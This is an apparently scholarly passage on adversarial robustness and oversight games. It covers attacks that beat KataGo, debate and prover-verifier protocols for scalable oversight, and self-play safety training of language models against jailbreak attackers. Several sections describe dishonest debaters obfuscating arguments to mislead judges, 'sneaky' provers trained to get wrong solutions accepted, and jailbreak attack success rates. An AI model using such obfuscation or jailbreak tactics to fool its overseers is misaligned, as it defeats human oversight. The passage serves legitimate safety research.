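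Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added cyclic positions as starting points for a small share of its self-play games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained a new attacker and a new defender in turn. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

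| Target | Attack | Positions the target examines per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training computation relative to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | None, network alone | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with cyclic positions in training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
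| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

The 2022 KataGo network took more than 15,000 days of training on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The early-pass attack took 20 V100 days and the cyclic attack about 2,220. A retrained cyclic attack won 78% of games against the transformer even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move.

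These win rates give lower bounds on exploitability. If the players draw colours at random, Go is symmetric, so its value is a 50% win rate whatever perfect play looks like. An opponent that wins 97.3% of games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50, even though KataGo at that setting is much stronger than any human. Strength is usually measured by results against opponents that play sensible Go, and they apparently didn't lead KataGo into these positions often enough to expose the weakness.

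The 42% result proves much less, because an opponent that wins fewer than half its games does not establish positive exploitability. It does show that the defender makes serious mistakes, since the attacker is otherwise a very weak player. A strong program that played normally and used the attack only when it was working would probably win more than half its games. The attack also transfers easily to human play. One author, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer.

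Much of KataGo's shortfall seems to come from what it was trained on. When cyclic positions made up just 0.08% of the starting positions in self-play, later networks learned to beat the original attack. In the nine-round experiment, which kept the same architecture throughout, each defender learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games. The architecture can therefore represent a good reply to each of these attacks, but the experiments don't show whether it can represent a good reply to all possible cyclic attacks.

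### Larger networks and more varied opponents

The exploitability comparison by Rudolph and colleagues cannot show whether larger networks help, because every method used three layers of 512 units. KataGo's history suggests that they might, but its network size and training data both changed. The attack by Wang and colleagues won 97.3% of games against a network with 40 blocks of layers, but needed another 1,155 processor-days of training to win 47% against a 60-block network from May 2023 at the same level of search. The newer network had also trained on cyclic positions, so the improvement may not be due to its size. More search reduced the attack's success against a fixed network, but examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move.

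Variety among opponents has better theoretical support, since fictitious play and PSRO converge to equilibrium in small games if every best response is exact. But in tests by Rudolph and colleagues, neither PSRO nor a neural version of fictitious play outperformed ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play. Training each PSRO opponent for longer increased exploitability. In Abrupt Dark Hex, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93 at the best tenth of settings, probably because fewer opponents fitted into the same budget. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original versions of both methods, so newer variants might do better.

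Ordinary self-play may need modifying only in some games. *GARIP* (2026) pulls the current strategy towards a running average of past ones, and reports that this helps in games where ordinary self-play cycles. In a board game without such cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and a newly trained opponent won only 25% of games against it.

In Go, the nine rounds of attack and defence made the program harder to beat at high levels of search, where the new attacker won only 4% of games. All nine attackers used versions of the cyclic attack that look almost the same to a human player, but the defenders did not learn a rule that covered them all. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but it would be difficult to produce. In their experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

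## Equilibrium guarantees for games between language models

Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, but people may be unable to tell which answers to hard questions are good. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Several proposals address it by having models play a game in which giving correct answers is the best strategy, so that a person only has to referee. The supporting theorems describe play at an equilibrium between players with specified powers, but the actual players are networks of a fixed size, and training may stop far from any equilibrium.

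### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The paper's theorem replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and puts no limit on the debaters' computation. If both debaters play optimally and may make polynomially many statements, debate gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

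For example, suppose the question is how many primes are below a 100-digit number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater names that half. The first debater then splits it in the same way. After about 330 rounds a single number remains, which the judge can easily test for primality. But the second debater has to know which half is wrong in every round, and the best known way of counting the primes takes on the order of 10^50 steps.

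Irving and colleagues hypothesise that debaters tell the truth in every equilibrium and that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. They also point out that limiting a debater's capacity can make a game with no hidden information behave as if it had some. In their experiment, debaters tried to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

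Later experiments used language models as debaters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. These results measure how well judges did with particular debaters, not whether a better debater could have misled the judge more often, so closeness to equilibrium remains an assumption.

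### Limiting the honest side's computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater, which argues for the correct answer and follows the rules, can win with polynomial computation even if its opponent has unlimited computation. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out a complete step-by-step argument, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows like T log T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed.

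People do not always agree, so a second version treats each human judgement as random. It assumes that if the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of judgements then grows as K², and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The constants are large enough that, even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of one disputed step.

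An honest debater that plays this strategy is safe against every opponent, including one that has not reached an equilibrium. The guarantee still depends on training having produced the honest strategy, which requires the model to predict human judgements accurately. The full argument must also be short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem for random judgements in Lean, a proof-checking language, but did not test it with trained debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with one model instead of two.

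### Obfuscated arguments

Debates that explore only part of a large argument are vulnerable to obfuscation. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the honest debater must name a range that does, which amounts to factoring x, and no one knows a fast way to do that.

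The honest debater factors x and wins if both debaters have unlimited computation, but can do little better than guess if both are limited to feasible computation. With one false claim among ten at each of ten levels, random guesses find the error with probability one in ten billion. The dishonest debater therefore almost always wins the limited game, even though the rules, the judge and the question are the same. Cryptographic generators that fool every efficient discriminator rely on a similar difference between what exists and what a limited player can find.

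Such arguments also arise outside cryptography. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that they emerged without prompting in earlier debate experiments. Writing out the whole argument avoids the problem but gives up the main attraction of debate, that a few well-chosen steps can settle a very long argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

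In prover-estimator debate, the second player no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into q subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error. The stakes grow from round to round, and a human judgement settles the last bet.

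In the factoring example, the estimator can reject the original claim without identifying the false subclaim. It can predict that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover can't identify the false subclaim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's probability is off by 0.1. The prover can win only a small amount from that error, and if it obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01.

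The guarantee requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. Even a correct argument loses if it is unstable. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. If a majority vote of five subclaims decides the conclusion and four of them are true, then ρ = 2, because two of the four would have to change. If all q subclaims must be true, ρ = q.

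According to the July 2026 version of the paper, this definition of stability corrects an earlier preprint, which used conditional probabilities and so had an error in its main theorem.

The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits first. For arguments with d levels, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of such an equilibrium and each of the two conditions fails on at most the same fraction of questions. With ρ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees more than 95% accuracy, but each player must be within 0.00016 of its best payoff. The bound on the estimator's size is proportional to q2^(3q)nd²/η², where n is the length of the question and η is the permitted error, here also 0.00016. For q = 5 this is about 1.7 × 10^14 times n, and each unit of the estimator may call a copy of the prover.

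Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, because a prover with good arguments can always earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/64 in this example. But if the estimator is poorly trained, a prover can also earn that much with wrong answers. The paper reports no experiments on this.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, that debater loses at once. Otherwise, its opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

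Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater states that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, about a quarter of the papers cited in support must be misreported, so checking one of them at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the debater instead states that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore rejects the second argument.

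With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 4^(−5), or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates on the same question raise this to 99%, whereas checking every branch takes 9.5 billion judgements when each claim has 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements at least proportional to ρ^d.

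Honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does, which is a stronger property than a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect this property to make training more stable. But if the payoff is the result of a single debate, a debater that always answers falsely may lose only one time in 1,024, so becoming honest would raise its chance of winning by less than 0.001. Debaters could therefore give only false answers and still be in a 0.001-approximate equilibrium. Repeating each debate thousands of times makes the penalty for false answers large enough to notice, but each repetition uses another human judgement.

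*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, not only on which answers a debate can certify. Honest equilibrium play may also not be enough for safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information they should not.

### Who commits first in prover-verifier games

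*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with one persuader. A verifier tries to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and a more powerful prover sends it a message arguing for "yes", whether or not that is right. The verifier should be complete, meaning that some prover can get every true "yes" accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover can get a false "yes" accepted. The paper assumes that the verifier's class contains a verifier with both properties, and compares eight orders of play, which fall into four groups.

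| Order of play | Does every equilibrium give a complete and sound verifier? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | No | The prover sends only uninformative messages |
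| Verifier sees the question before committing | No | The verifier adopts a fixed answer to that question |

A verifier that commits first does best with a sound rule, because the prover will exploit any unsound one. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any information in the prover's messages to reject false claims, so the prover does best by giving none.

Anil and colleagues tested how close their players came to equilibrium. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image was blue, but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the sign's location. Anil and colleagues trained both networks with alternating gradient steps, then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. When the verifier accepted a claim, it was right every time against the retrained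 prover and 99% of the time against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right when it accepted a claim under either attack. A failed attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and Anil and colleagues caution that hard-to-find false proofs may exist.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the verifier-first version to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. They prove that a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium corresponds exactly to a complete and sound verifier if the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. A language model can represent only some of these functions, so a verifier could be in equilibrium against language models and still accept false solutions that none of them would write. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge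 this mismatch and aim for an approximate local equilibrium.

The experiments used models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. In each round, a small verifier learned from solutions by earlier provers, and a larger prover then learned to play two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, including with attacks it had not seen in training, which are a partial test of its soundness. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

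The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a drop in accuracy that the paper calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this drop by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. Equilibria of the new game correspond to faithful, checkable translations. In experiments, training was stable and the solutions became easier to follow without becoming less accurate, but the paper leaves measuring the benefit for human readers to future work.

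### A defender trained by self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies an equilibrium argument to safety training. An attacker writes a prompt and a defender replies. The defender's payoff is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and up to 1 for a safe and helpful reply. The paper's theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt.

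The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt produced an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's payoff to −1. The defender's equilibrium payoff would then be −1, but it could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. The same argument works for an approximate equilibrium, as long as neither player can gain 1/2 or more by changing strategy.

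The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. For a defender that samples, the proof shows only that the average payoff on each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies score 1 and unsafe replies score −1, a defender could reply unsafely 40% of the time and still average 0.2.

The theorem also requires an attacker that can send any chosen prompt every time and a defender that can refuse everything. In training, the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests and earns a reward for preserving their intent, while the defender loses reward if it refuses harmless ones. Liu and colleagues interpret these rules as limits on the players' strategies and state that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the limits exclude both strategies used in the proof. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts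 could replace the one that refuses everything. The attacker's strategy is harder to replace, because if the attacker can send the damaging prompt only half the time, the defender can make up the loss on the other half. A single network also plays both roles, so neither player can change its strategy independently.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 26,000 seed prompts, and another model judged safety. By the end of training, nearly 100% of the defender's replies to its training opponent were harmless. The table shows the percentage of other attacks that succeeded before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, PAIR repeatedly refines a single prompt, and X-Teaming spreads an attack over several conversation turns.

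| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 76 → 66 |

These results show that the Nash gap is large, although Liu and colleagues did not measure it. The WildJailbreak test used deterministic replies, so an unrestricted attacker needs only one successful prompt to limit the defender's payoff to −1, while the defender could guarantee 0 by refusing everything. The gap in the theorem's game is therefore at least 1, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

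Self-play training was still useful. WildJailbreak attacks on the largest model succeeded 50.5% of the time when the defender was trained against fixed prompts, compared with 37.2% after self-play with the same additional fine-tuning. The self-play model also continued to answer about 96% of harmless requests on an over-refusal test. Training against a changing defender also kept the attacks varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks under self-play, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. For the two larger models, the improvement was smallest against X-Teaming, which uses multi-turn attacks that were not available to the attacker in training.
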